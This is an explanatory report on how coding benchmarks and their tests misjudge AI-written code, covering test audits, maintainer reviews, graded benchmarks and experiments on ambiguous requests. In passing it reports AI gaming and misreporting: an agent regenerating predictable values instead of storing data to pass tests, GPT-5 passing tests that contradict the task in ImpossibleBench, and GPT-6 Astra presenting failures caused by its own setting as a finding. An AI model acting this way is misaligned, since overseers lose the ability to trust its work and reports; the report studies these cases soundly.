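In one example, the issue asked developers to change how a database program passes a password to another program. The reference patch converted the password to text first, but 25 AI patches didn't. They passed the original test because its password was the word "secret", which is already text. They failed the new test, which used a password that wasn't text, such as a number. The new test seems fair, since few people would want a numeric password to cause a failure, but the requirement came from the reference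 patch and the other program's behaviour, not from the request.

A harder benchmark doesn't necessarily have better tests. The same method lowered scores by an average of 16.5 points on 150 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, a newer benchmark where the best agent then scored 45.9%, compared with 14.6 points on SWE-Bench Verified.

In everyday use there are often no hidden tests, and an agent may write its own tests. Wu, Feng and colleagues used AI-written tests to accept or reject patches on 449 tasks, then checked the patches with the benchmark's hidden tests. Among patches that passed the AI-written tests, 21.8% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's and 33.0% of GPT-4o's failed the hidden ones. After the models revised their patches in response to the AI-written tests, more patches passed those tests, but the shares of passing patches that failed the hidden tests rose to 25.5% and 35.9%. Both models are well behind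 those of late 2026, but the experiment shows that a patch and its tests can rest on the same misreading of the request, a risk that better models share.

### Tests that reject right answers

A strict test suite can also fail a program that does what the task asks. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each task. They found serious faults in the tests or the task description in 59.4% of them:

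- In 35.5%, the tests enforced details of the implementation that the task didn't require.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked for extra functions that the task never mentioned.
- The remaining 5.1% had other faults.

One task was to make a diagram-drawing tool read the type annotations in Python code. The tests imported a function named get_annotation, which the developer had created in the fix. The task description didn't include that name, so a patch that draws the right diagram with a differently named function fails at the import, before any test runs. In another task, the developer had fixed three problems at once, but the description covered only one. Models often fixed that one correctly and then failed the tests for the other two.

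The 59.4% applies only to the tasks OpenAI audited, which it chose because o3 had trouble passing them. It amounts to 82 faulty tasks, or 16% of the benchmark's 500. That is probably an undercount, and it is little evidence of how many tasks have tests that are too lenient, because o3 would usually have passed those tasks and they would have been left out of the sample.

Even so, 16% is well above an earlier estimate by the research group Epoch AI. In *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, Brand and Denain (2025) examined 40 of the 85 tasks that none of five leading systems had solved. They judged 14 of the 40 invalid and estimated that 5% to 10% of the whole benchmark was invalid. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page still gave that estimate but also labelled the benchmark "Flawed".

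A model can pass an unfair test if it has seen the reference patch in training. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that its staff had considered almost impossible. One required a new setting called edit_only, which the task description did not explicitly ask for. The model's reasoning included the fact that the setting had appeared in version 4.1 of the software, and the model added it. Passing that task shows that the model had learned what the developers did, not that it had worked out what the issue asked for.

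### Faults in a newer benchmark

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. The next day, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reported an audit of 100 randomly chosen tasks from the new benchmark. The most common fault was lenient tests. For example, one task was to let people register on a website with an invitation and no email address, but both of its tests supplied an email address.

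In another task, the tests required the wrong answer. The developers had mistakenly made the software's "is not one of" operator do the same as "is one of". The number 3 is not in the list [5, 3.14159, 4], so the operator should return true, but the test required false. The developers later corrected this, but the benchmark had copied the earlier version, so an agent that followed the written task would fail. ImpossibleBench (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) contains tasks whose tests were altered to contradict the written task, and OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76% of the tasks in one version based on SWE-bench.

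In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI describes its later audit of all 731 public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro. An automatic filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents investigated these by running tests and reading the surrounding code, and a researcher made the final decision. Separately, five software engineers reviewed each task. The agents and researcher found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the benchmark), and the engineers found 249 (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

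The faults were overly strict tests, descriptions that omitted things the tests required, weak coverage (tests that missed much of the requested feature), and misleading descriptions. The engineers chose weak coverage as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% for the agents and researcher. People may be better at noticing what tests leave out.

The best model had passed 80.3% of these 731 tasks, or about 587. If 200 were broken, only 531 were sound, so the model must have passed at least 56 broken ones. Weak tests could explain about 30 of these, according to the agents' and researcher's count. On the rest, the model passed even though the description was misleading or omitted something the tests required.

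### Weak tests and vague tasks

The audits found two kinds of problem that need different remedies. When a task has a definite right answer but the tests fail to check it, people can add tests. Krentsel and colleagues call this an evaluation gap. When the task leaves the answer open, there is a requirement gap, and adding a test can't show which answer is right, so whoever writes the test has to choose one.

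Some requirements that nobody wrote down but everybody would accept fall between these. Krentsel and colleagues, for example, had not thought to state that a data store must keep its data. An agent told to speed up the store made it six times faster by recreating the benchmark's predictable values on demand instead of storing them, and the modified store passed every correctness test. A test with unpredictable values would expose this, and no user would dispute the failure.

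| What the written task settles | Example | What a new test can do |
|---|---|---|
| The right answer | Missing data in one input of the curve-fitting function | Catch the wrong patch |
| Not the answer itself, but context makes it clear | The data store that didn't keep data | Catch the wrong program, once somebody thinks of the test |
| Neither the answer nor enough context | The drawing surface of a reloaded figure | Enforce one choice among several |
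| An answer that the existing tests contradict | The "is not one of" operator | Nothing, until somebody corrects the old test |

Whether a description is truly vague or only lacks context depends partly on how much the reader knows. OpenAI gave its investigating agents access to each project's code because nearby code and the project's conventions often settle what the description leaves out. An agent that studies a project well can therefore recover some of the developers' intent without asking them. Studying the code would not have helped with the reloaded figure, since Wang and colleagues also had access to it and still couldn't decide.

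A vague task needs more information from somebody who knows the answer. To try to supply it, SWE-Bench Pro adds a list of requirements to each task, based partly on the reference patch. This makes it fairer to test for those details, but Wu, Feng and colleagues point out that it also changes the task, because an agent working from the original issue would have had to infer those details or ask about them. The LessWrong audit found that many of the lists went well beyond what the tests checked.

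### Why stricter tests still measure agreement with the reference

EvalPlus gets its expected results by running a reference solution, and SWE-ABS keeps only tests that the reference patch passes. Either way, mistakes in the reference can carry over into the tests, so correct code can fail.

Adding tests to such a suite can only reduce the number of patches it accepts. At first, the added tests mostly reject patches with plain errors. If people kept adding tests for every way a patch could differ from the reference, the suite would eventually accept only patches that behave exactly like the reference, including in details the developer never thought about. A rising rejection rate can therefore mean that the tests are catching more errors, enforcing more arbitrary details, or both.

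Some audits try to separate wrong patches from those that only differ from the reference. Yu, Cao and colleagues asked three language models to vote on whether each altered patch was equivalent to the reference, and loosened tests that rejected patches judged equivalent. This protects patches that produce the same behaviour with different code, but the tests can still reject a patch that behaves differently in a way the user would also have accepted.

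The reference isn't always right either. Wu, Feng and colleagues describe a study of 638 patches to Java programs in which generated tests found differences from the reference in 16 of the 257 patches that people had labelled correct. Ten of those 16 labels were mistaken. The other six differences were false alarms, caused either by inputs that the program wasn't meant to handle or by imperfections or optimisations in the reference.

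A reference patch is still good evidence of what a project's developers wanted, because they accepted it, though they might also have accepted a different one. METR asked developers about patches that pass the tests and found that they would turn down many of them (*Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main*, 2026).

Stricter checks don't always need a reference. Wu, Feng and colleagues report that the tool Opad, which looked only for crashes and memory errors, rejected 321 of 427 wrong patches from older automatic repair programs without any knowledge of what the patched programs were for. The other 106 produced no error that Opad could detect. One patch in the evaluation fixed its target bug correctly but triggered a crash from an unrelated fault already in the program. Whether that patch deserved rejection depended on what the developers had asked it to fix.

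## People's judgements of code that passed its tests

Researchers can run more tests on a patch that has already passed, or they can ask people who know the project whether they would accept it. Open-source projects routinely review patches this way. A developer submits a pull request, which is a patch with a request to add it to the project. A maintainer, one of the people responsible for the project, then merges it or asks for changes. Maintainers can spot wrong behaviour that the tests missed, but they also care about qualities that few people would call correctness, such as readability.

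### Fifteen patches reviewed by hand

METR's *Research Update* (2025) compares test results with human review. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, gave 18 real tasks to an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Fifteen came from stdlib, a large JavaScript library, and three from Hypothesis, a Python testing tool. The projects' developers had needed 1.3 hours per task on average. The agent couldn't see the tests the developers had written for their solutions, and 38% of its attempts passed them.

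METR's staff then read one attempt at each of 15 tasks and judged whether the project could merge it without substantial further work. Four of the 15 had passed all the tests, but none was ready to merge.

| Problem | Patches that passed the tests (4) | Patches that failed (11) |
|---|---|---|
| Main function missing or wrong | 25% | 100% |
| Too few tests included with the patch | 100% | 91% |
| Documentation missing or below standard | 75% | 89% |
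| Formatting, style-check or type errors | 75% | 73% |
| Other problems with code quality | 50% | 64% |

METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix a patch that had passed its tests, about a third of the time the developers had taken to do the whole task.

One task was to write a function that cuts out part of a text without splitting emoji made of several characters. The agent's function behaved the same as the developers' and passed their 26 test cases. The reviewer still found four kinds of problem, including missing tests and documentation. The code was also long-winded, with redundant checks, and did not use a counting function that the project already had.

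Another task was to write a function that runs a given operation on every item in a list. The agent's version returned the list afterwards and skipped empty positions, while the developers' version did neither. Neither the request nor the tests covered these points, and METR's reviewer couldn't tell which behaviour was right, though a maintainer might have known.

The reviewers were not maintainers of these projects, and they knew that an AI system had written the patches. They did not grade the developers' own patches in the same way, so there is no baseline. The study had only four passing patches and is best read as a set of examples.

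### What maintainers would merge

METR (2026) corrected most of these weaknesses in a larger study. Four active maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written patches for 95 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Two maintain scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. The others maintain Sphinx, a documentation generator, and pytest, a testing tool. The patches came from five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025, and the main analysis used only patches that had passed the benchmark's tests.

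The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged. METR told them that some patches were human-written but not which ones. They accepted 68% of the human patches and roughly a third to a half of the AI patches that had passed the tests.

To adjust for noise in the reviews, METR divided the AI results by the 68% baseline. For example, a model whose patches the maintainers would merge on 34% of tasks gets an adjusted score of 50%. After this adjustment, scores based on the maintainers' decisions averaged 24 percentage points below those from the automatic tests, and the maintainers would still have rejected about half of the AI patches that passed.

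In the baseline, these maintainers rejected about a third of the patches their own projects had once accepted. Reviewers disagree enough that one maintainer's rejection is weak evidence that a patch is wrong. Some of the rejected patches may have had real faults, though, or the projects may have raised their standards since.

Fussiness over the last details explains at most part of the gap. The maintainers also rated how close each patch was to being mergeable, and the human patches averaged about 90%. When METR counted every patch rated above 80% as a success, the models' scores were still roughly half their scores on the automatic tests. Wrongly rejected patches also had little effect on the comparison. The maintainers looked at failed patches for 27 tasks and found only one task where the tests had rejected a valid fix.

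The gap was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Only one person reviewed the pytest patches, so the larger gap there could be due to a strict reviewer, pytest's demanding conventions or worse patches.

Some of the study's conditions favoured the AI patches. METR removed leftover debugging files and asked the maintainers to ignore missing tests, though every passing patch in the earlier study would have needed to add tests. Other conditions worked against the AI patches. The agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise a patch after review. The maintainers may also have recognised the human patches, which are already part of their projects, or guessed from the style that a patch was AI-written.

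METR therefore doesn't claim that the agents were incapable of writing acceptable patches, and it expects better instructions would fix many of the problems. The models are also well behind those of late 2026.

The maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection: the patch didn't properly fix the problem, it broke other code, or the code was of poor quality. Quality was a bigger problem for OpenAI's GPT-5 than for Anthropic's models, and most of the improvement from Claude 4 Opus to Claude 4.5 Sonnet was in quality. But the technology news site The Decoder reported that many of the rejections were for basic functional errors.

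### Turning a decision to merge into a score

Human review is slow, and its results depend on the reviewer. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, instead asks maintainers to write down their standards in advance so that a computer can apply them to any patch. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes the first version of the resulting benchmark, which has 150 tasks from 36 open-source projects. More than 20 maintainers worked on it, spending over 40 hours on each task.

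The grading has four steps:

1. A maintainer writes a short task description and lists what a patch must do to be acceptable.
2. The maintainer marks each criterion as a blocker, which would stop a merge, or a non-blocker, such as readability, and gives it a weight.
3. The maintainer turns each criterion into an automatic check.
4. A patch that fails any blocker scores zero. Any other patch scores the weighted share of the criteria it meets.

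Many of the checks are ordinary tests. If a patch uses a different function name from the reference, a language model can adapt the tests. That would avoid the unfair failures in SWE-bench Verified where the tests required a name that the task never mentioned. Another check runs the agent's own tests on the old code. They must fail there, because a test that passes on the old code doesn't detect the problem. Others limit which files and how many lines a patch may change. For matters such as readability, a language model grades the patch against the maintainer's written criterion.

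The maintainers also test the criteria. They check that a deliberately bad solution fails, to make sure the criteria aren't too lenient, and that a valid solution different from the reference passes, to make sure they aren't too strict.

In one task, the agent must write a function called LOG_WARNING and use it for every warning that a program prints. The function adds the word "warning" and sends the message to standard error. For warnings several lines long, Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line and wrote the rest directly to standard error. The user sees the same text, but the patch fails a blocker. If somebody later changes LOG_WARNING to send warnings elsewhere, only the first line of each multi-line warning will go there.

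Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) keeps this method but uses larger tasks and 43% more blockers. It puts more weight on what Cognition calls thoroughness, which is meeting requirements that an agent should be able to infer from the request and the existing code. For example, if the request describes a bug in one part of the program and a parallel part has the same bug, a thorough agent fixes both.

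At launch, Claude Opus 5.5 came first with 45.5%, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 42.8% and Grok 4.7 with 28.6%. The best result so far appears to be 49.1%, which Anthropic reported for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026).

At least 49.1% of the attempts must have cleared every blocker, and probably more did, because an acceptable patch can still lose points on non-blockers. So 49.1% isn't necessarily the share of patches that maintainers would merge. The score also doesn't separate patches that don't work from patches that work but fail for another reason, so it can't show how often code that passes its tests is unacceptable, which METR measured.

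FrontierCode 2.0 also casts doubt on human review as a standard, because maintainers, like tests, can pass flawed code. In 80% of its tasks, the reference solution differs from the patch that the project originally merged. Cognition says its audits often found subtle edge cases in the merged patches, and in one project an AI agent found a security vulnerability that the maintainers had let through.

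### Which objections concern correctness

The reviewers' objections fall into four groups, and only some of them are about what the program does.

| Objection | Example | Is it about correctness? |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong behaviour | A patch fixes a bug in one place and leaves the same bug in another | Yes |
| Broken neighbouring code | A patch fixes the reported problem but stops another feature from working | Yes |
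| Style and maintainability | The text-cutting function did not use the project's existing counting function | No, if correctness means behaviour |
| Unrequested changes | A patch reorganises files that have nothing to do with the task | Only if the changes alter behaviour |

Objections in the first two groups show that the tests were too weak, but the missing information didn't necessarily have to come from the user. An engineer who knows the project can see, for example, that a bug occurs in two places. But somebody with authority over the project has to decide whether the list function in METR's first study should return the list.

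If correctness is only about behaviour, style can't affect it. Two programs that do the same thing on every input meet the same behavioural specifications, however badly one of them is written. The maintainer may still have good reason to reject the badly written one, since somebody will have to change it later. In that case the user wants something from the source code itself, beyond what the program does.

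The LOG_WARNING patch is a borderline case. It behaves correctly today, and the objection is about what could happen after a future change. But the request was to use the new function for every warning, so a maintainer could reasonably say the agent did only part of the job.

The definition of "correct" therefore determines how strongly METR's larger study supports the claim that correctness depends on the user. The study is good evidence that passing the tests leaves out much of what maintainers want, but it does not show that half of all passing patches behave wrongly. The strictest audit of SWE-bench Verified, *SWE-ABS*, rejected 15% to 20% of passing patches for their behaviour. The two studies used different agents and only some of the same tasks, but the lower rejection rate in *SWE-ABS* suggests that many of the maintainers' objections concerned something other than behaviour, or behaviour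 that even the stricter tests missed.

Developers can also automate many of the rules that don't concern behaviour. Three of the four passing patches in METR's first study had formatting, style-check or type errors, which software tools routinely detect, although METR had told the agent to run the project's style checks. In the second study, the maintainers didn't have those tools, so they may have rejected some patches for faults that the tools would normally catch.

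FrontierCode automates even the rule about multi-line warnings, but a maintainer first had to think of that rule, and it's useful for only one task. A formatting rule, by contrast, takes little work because a project can write it once and apply it to every patch. Spending more than 40 hours of a maintainer's time on each task makes sense for a benchmark that will grade many models, but nobody would spend that long specifying a change that takes an hour to make.

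Whether people accept code also depends on the project's conventions. METR notes that stdlib and Hypothesis are mature projects with hundreds of contributors and need unusually high standards of documentation and testing. Someone who wants a script to rename holiday photos might accept code that those projects would reject. Projects may also change their requirements as AI agents write and review more of their code. For example, documentation for human newcomers could become less important.

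### Tests and instructions as predictors of preference

If users want more than the right behaviour, test results alone should be a poor guide to which AI models they prefer. Zhong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) examined this using 31 models in *SWE-IF*, first released as *Vibe Checker*. They took 2,195 programming problems from two existing benchmarks and added five instructions to each from a list of 30. These instructions don't change what the program should do. They include keeping lines under a certain length, limiting the number of branches in a function and writing documentation in a particular format. Software can check whether a model has followed each one.

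Zhong and colleagues compared the models' results with their ratings on LMArena, a website where people vote for the better of two AI answers. The coding ratings rest on more than 800,000 votes. For each model, they combined the share of instructions it followed, I, with the share of the original problems it solved, F, into a single score:

α × I + (1 − α) × F

They then looked for the value of α, between 0 and 1, at which this score best matched the ratings. On the benchmark of everyday programming tasks, the best value was 0.4 when they compared the scores themselves and 0.7 when they compared only the models' rankings. Following instructions predicted the rankings better than solving the problems did on those tasks, but the reverse was true on contest problems.

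This is indirect evidence about what people want from a program. The comparison has at most one data point per model, and nobody voted on the programs that the researchers tested. The voters hadn't asked for the 30 instructions, so a model that follows them may be better in other ways that people like. The researchers picked the best α using the same ratings, from a range that included 0 and 1, so the mixture was bound to do at least as well as either measure alone. But it won by a clear margin. Zhong and colleagues also cite Copilot Arena, where programmers choose between snippets of code. Its rankings of models correlated weakly or even negatively with their test scores on popular benchmarks.

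The extra instructions made the programs less likely to work, although none of them was about behaviour. With five extra instructions, models solved about 6% fewer problems on average. Claude 4 Opus, which followed instructions best on the everyday tasks, obeyed all five less than half the time when given them all at once. A user who asks for a particular style may therefore get a program that is less likely to work. Style and behaviour are both easy to check automatically, but only the user can decide how much of one to give up for the other.

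### Epoch AI's tests on its own work

People can also grade AI work that has no tests. Epoch AI gives models tasks that its staff do regularly, such as planning research projects and designing charts, and grades the results by the standards it applies to employees. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch AI could hand the task over to the model.

In *We tried to automate Epoch* (October 2026), Hong, Burnham and Bye reported that the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%, but that Epoch AI would have rejected or sent back the work on every task. The models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on open-ended ones.

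In one of the failures, GPT-6 Astra had to run a small trial of other AI models and set their output length limit too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported the missing answers as an important finding about the models' abilities. A check that the experiment had finished and produced a results file would have passed, but an employee who knew what the trial was for could see that the low limit had made the result misleading.

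The following month, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six recent models met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 17 points higher, although they score about the same on Epoch AI's index of benchmark results. Two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre.

These results are weaker evidence about code than METR's, because much of the work isn't programming and the models didn't first have to pass tests. They also come from a single employer with its own house style. The gap can close when the requirements are simple. Hong and colleagues dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step.

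Hong also found that the models preferred their own output to better work by people. A developer who replaces a human reviewer with a language model could therefore approve work that a person would reject. FrontierCode reduces this risk by giving its AI grader a maintainer's written criterion to apply, but the grader can't make up for a criterion that the maintainer forgot to write.

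## Experiments with ambiguous requests and with asking the user

Researchers can measure how knowing the user's intent affects a program by varying how much they tell the programmer about it while keeping the tests the same. If removing a sentence from the request lowers the scores, that sentence contained information the programmer couldn't work out alone. In most of these experiments, the programmers are AI models.

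### Small problems with a requirement removed

Wu and Fard (2024), in *HumanEvalComm*, rewrote the 164 HumanEval problems by hand. One problem asks for a function that adds 1 to every number in a list and gives two worked examples. It became three different problems:

- **Ambiguous:** the text says to add "a number", and the examples still add 1.
- **Inconsistent:** the text says to add 1, but the examples add 2.
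- **Incomplete:** the text breaks off after "incremented", and the examples are gone.

Some problems were damaged in two ways at once, which brought the total to 762 descriptions. Each model was prompted to either write code or ask questions. If a model asked questions, GPT-3.5 answered them with access to the original problem, and the model then wrote its program.

GPT-3.5 solved 65.6% of the original problems and 31.3% of the altered ones. It asked a question about only 14% of the altered problems, although the prompt offered the choice every time. Missing information lowered its score more than contradictions did. It solved 28% of the incomplete problems and 53% of the inconsistent ones. Wu and Fard then built an agent that made GPT-3.5 write a program first and then look for questions to ask about it. The agent asked questions 73% of the time and solved 39.6% of the altered problems,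 but it also asked needless questions about the original, clear problems.

Graduate students checked a sample of the answering model's replies. They found that, for the four open models in the study, it revealed the missing requirement in about a third or more of the cases where the model being tested hadn't asked anything. Those models' scores are therefore too high. For GPT-3.5, this happened less than 1% of the time.

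In *DevIntent*, Haing, Vidra and Setty (2026) looked only at programs that had passed a test. They took 49 problems from HumanEval+, the extended version of HumanEval made with EvalPlus. They removed requirements from the descriptions and turned each removed requirement into a hidden test. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 saw the shortened request and one test that a program could pass by following that request alone. Each model wrote five programs per problem and could not ask questions.

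Sonnet's programs passed the visible test 94.3% of the time and GPT-4.1's 92.7%. Of the passing programs for each problem, an average of 54.5% and 63.5% failed at least one hidden test. How to read those figures depends on what the hidden tests required:

| What the models read | Requirement removed | Programs that met it |
|---|---|---|
| Return the prime factors of a number | In ascending order | All ten |
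| Return the unique elements of a list | In ascending order | None that passed the visible test |
| Swap the case of each letter and leave other characters unchanged | If there are no letters, reverse the text | None of the five reported |

The usual method for finding prime factors produces them in ascending order, so the models met that requirement without being told about it. Only some users would want a list of unique elements sorted. Nobody could have guessed the last requirement, which contradicts the shortened request because reversing "1234" changes characters that were meant to stay the same. The two headline figures mix all these cases. They show that code can pass a test even when it is based on a wrong reading of the request, but not how often real requests leave out something that matters. Haing and colleagues acknowledge that one person decided what the imaginary developer wanted.

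### Real projects, with and without questions

Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Ambig-SWE*, did the same with the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified, which human reviewers had already screened for vagueness. Six models worked on them in three settings:

- **Full:** the agent read the original issue.
- **Hidden:** the agent read a summary by GPT-4o, which had orders to leave out what a programmer would need.
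- **Interaction:** the agent read the summary and had to put questions, at most three times, to a simulated user. This was GPT-4o with the original issue and a list of the files that needed changing.

Every model did better when it asked questions than when it didn't, by as much as 74% in relative terms, but still did worse than when it had the full issue. After asking questions, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of its full-issue score, DeepSeek-v2 59% and Llama 3.1 70B 54%.

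The prompt in that experiment required the agent to ask questions. To test whether models detect missing information on their own, Vijayvargiya and colleagues mixed full issues with summaries and made questions optional. They told the agent in a mild prompt that it could ask if anything was unclear, and in a strong one that success depended on asking.

| Model | Summaries it didn't ask about, mild prompt | Summaries it didn't ask about, strong prompt | Full issues it asked about anyway, strong prompt |
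|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 18% | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 81% | 10% | 36% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 97% | 66% | 6% |
| DeepSeek-v2 | 31% | 94% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 57% | 6% | 93% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 100% | 100% | 0% |

Only the two Sonnet models were good at telling full issues from summaries. Claude Sonnet 4 was right 89% of the time under the strong prompt, and Claude Sonnet 3.5 was right 84% of the time under a third prompt of medium strength. Under the strong prompt, Llama asked about nearly everything, while Qwen never asked, although it solves the full issues about as well as Claude Sonnet 4. So a model that programs well doesn't necessarily ask when it needs to. These models are old, but *CONTRA* (2026), which tests agents built on GPT-5.5 and other recent models, reports that agents left to decide for themselves still often fail to ask necessary questions.

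The best recent figures come from *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which uses 100 tasks based on jobs from the freelance platform Upwork that each paid at least $4,000. The agent gets an incomplete request for new software, can question a simulated client without limit, and then has to write the program with no further help. A task is solved only if the program passes every acceptance test. Li and colleagues also tested two of the nine models with no client contact and with the complete requirements.

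| Model | No contact with the client | After asking questions | Complete requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% |

GPT-5.6 Luna failed a quarter of the tasks even with complete requirements, so missing information did not cause those failures. Withholding the requirements lowered its success rate by another 69 percentage points, and asking the user restored 43 of those points. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, solved 67% of the tasks after asking.

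Li and colleagues quizzed a separate copy of each agent about the requirements after the agent had talked with the client. Depending on the model, the agents got 3% to 6% of the initially hidden requirements wrong even though the client had fully explained them. Where an agent's answer was wrong, its code passed the matching tests 34% to 68% of the time, compared with 86% to 91% where the answer was right.

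### Missing facts and missing wishes

It would be a mistake to put the whole of these losses down to intent. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026), in *Asking What Matters*, sorted the details that SWE-bench issues leave out into six categories and removed them in different combinations. Across 700 altered issues, an agent running the open model Seed OSS 36B fell from 43.8% solved to 23.7%. Error information, such as the message a program prints when it crashes, had the strongest link with success. A description of the behaviour the user expected had a weaker one. (The estimates overlap too much to settle the order.)

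When researchers shorten an issue, they remove both facts about the program, such as an error message, and the user's wishes about what the program should do instead. Losing either kind of information lowers the agent's score, even though an agent can often recover an error message by making the program crash again. The simulated user in Ambig-SWE could also tell the agent which files to change, which an agent can find out by reading the code. Claude Sonnet 3.5 solved 60% of the issues where it got that information and 38% of the others.

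The near-zero scores in SWE-Clar have a similar explanation. The acceptance tests can run a program only if it has the expected commands, inputs and outputs, and the agent learns some of those from the client. An agent that guessed everything else right but chose a different command would fail. A real client might not care about the command's name, or might care a great deal if other software has to use it.

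Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig studied which questions are worth asking a user. They found that good questions concern things the user can see, and that asking about a program's internal state usually gets no useful answer. Asking more questions often didn't improve results and sometimes made them worse. They trained a small model to ask about details that matter and that users can supply. It did as well as GPT-5 while asking an average of 3.0 questions per issue instead of 5.1.

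### TiCoder

A user who doesn't realise that a request is ambiguous can't clear it up unprompted, and an open question such as "What exactly do you want?" won't help much. TiCoder, which *Interactive Code Generation via Test-Driven User-Intent Formalization* (2022) introduced, shows the user a concrete case instead. Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-Based Test-Driven Interactive Code Generation*, describe how it works:

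1. A language model writes many candidate programs for the request, and many candidate tests.
2. TiCoder runs every test on every program.
3. It ranks the tests by how evenly they split the programs. A test's score is the smaller of the two groups (programs that pass and programs that fail) divided by the larger.
4. It shows the user the top test and asks whether it is right. The user can answer yes, no, or that the function isn't meant to handle such an input.
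5. After a yes, it discards the programs that fail the test. After a no, it discards those that pass.
6. It repeats this for a few rounds, then returns the remaining programs with the tests that the user approved.

Lahiri gives the example of a user who asks for "the shared elements from two lists". The user accepts a first test, in which [1,2,3] and [2,3,4] should give [2,3]. The user rejects a second test, in which [1,2,2] and [2,2,3] should give [2,2], because each shared number should appear only once.

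Suppose six of ten candidate programs return each shared number once and four repeat it. All ten pass the first test, so its score is 0/10 = 0 and the user's answer eliminates none of them. Four pass the second test and six fail, so its score is 4/6, or about 0.67. The user answers no, which eliminates the four. A user who wanted the repeats would have answered yes and eliminated the other six. Either answer settles whether to repeat shared numbers, which the request left open.

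However, a no from the user rules out only the programs that give the rejected output. A program that ignores any number occurring twice in a list would pass the first test and return the empty list on the second, so the no would not rule it out, nor would it rule out the programs that return [2]. The user has to supply the right answer to eliminate the faulty program, and a second version of TiCoder asks for that answer.

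### Fifteen programmers

Fakhoury and colleagues tested three assistants with 15 programmers, nine of them from academia. Each programmer did three tasks, one with each assistant. For each task, the researchers had chosen five AI suggestions in advance, one right and four wrong, and the programmer had to say which, if any, was right. The first assistant showed all five. The second asked two yes-or-no questions about tests and showed only the suggestions consistent with the answers. The third did the same but asked for the tests' expected outputs instead of yes-or-no answers.

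Participants judged the code correctly 40% of the time with no questions, 84% when TiCoder asked yes-or-no questions and 64% when it asked them to supply outputs. Only the rise to 84% was statistically significant. With either version of TiCoder, participants reported much less mental effort and took no longer than without it.

Part of the gain came from the study's design, because the researchers picked tests that were sure to remove at least one wrong suggestion. With 15 people and three short functions, the study was also too small to measure the effect precisely. One task was to find the smallest number missing from a sorted list, counting from 0. Every participant accepted the correct answer, 0, when it was proposed for the list [1,2,4,6], but half wrote 3 when asked to supply the answer themselves. TiCoder treats the user's answer as final, so it then discarded the correct program.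 Fakhoury and colleagues therefore want users to be able to skip a question.

Fakhoury and colleagues replaced the user with each benchmark's reference solutions so that they could test more problems than people could manage. They call the results an upper bound because the reference solutions are free of the mistakes that users make.

| Model and benchmark | No questions | One yes-or-no answer | Five yes-or-no answers |
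|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-32k, MBPP | 67.1% | 81.6% | 83.7% |
| GPT-4-32k, HumanEval | 60.7% | 76.1% | 79.5% |
| code-davinci-002, HumanEval | 30.5% | 51.7% | 74.4% |

Most of GPT-4's gain came from the user's first answer. Putting all the benchmark's tests in the prompt raised GPT-4's score to 80.9% on MBPP and 70.4% on HumanEval, and a single answer raised it slightly more. A model can still write a program that fails a test in its prompt, whereas TiCoder runs the test and discards the programs that fail.

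### Misreadings that every candidate shares

TiCoder scores tests by how much the candidates disagree on them. If all the candidates misread the request in the same way, every test scores 0, and TiCoder has no basis for choosing among them. A user shown one of these tests could still reveal the misreading by answering no, but TiCoder ranks such tests last.

DevIntent suggests that this is common. For 45 of the 47 problems on which Sonnet 4.6 passed the visible test at least once, either all of its passing programs met the hidden requirements or none did. The same was true of GPT-4.1 on 42 of 46 problems. On roughly half the problems, every passing program from a model failed the hidden tests. Five programs per problem is a small sample, and TiCoder's benchmark runs used a hundred. But when a model's programs follow one reading this consistently, generating more of them is a slow way to find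 another. If every candidate program for "remove duplicates" keeps one copy of each item, a user who wanted all the copies removed is never asked about that option.

A person who knows the subject might think to ask the user even though the programs all agreed, and a model told to list possible readings of the request instead of writing programs might too. Either could still miss the right reading.

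### How much a strong model can infer

The main objection to this line of research is that researchers create the ambiguity by deleting information, while a good programmer with ordinary context can usually fill the gaps. HumanEvalComm provides incidental evidence for this. It reports that it was very hard to make a problem ambiguous through vague wording alone. Changing "sort the array descendingly" to "sort the array" did little, because the worked examples still showed the order. The paper had to add a false alternative, as in "sort the array (descendingly or ascendingly)".

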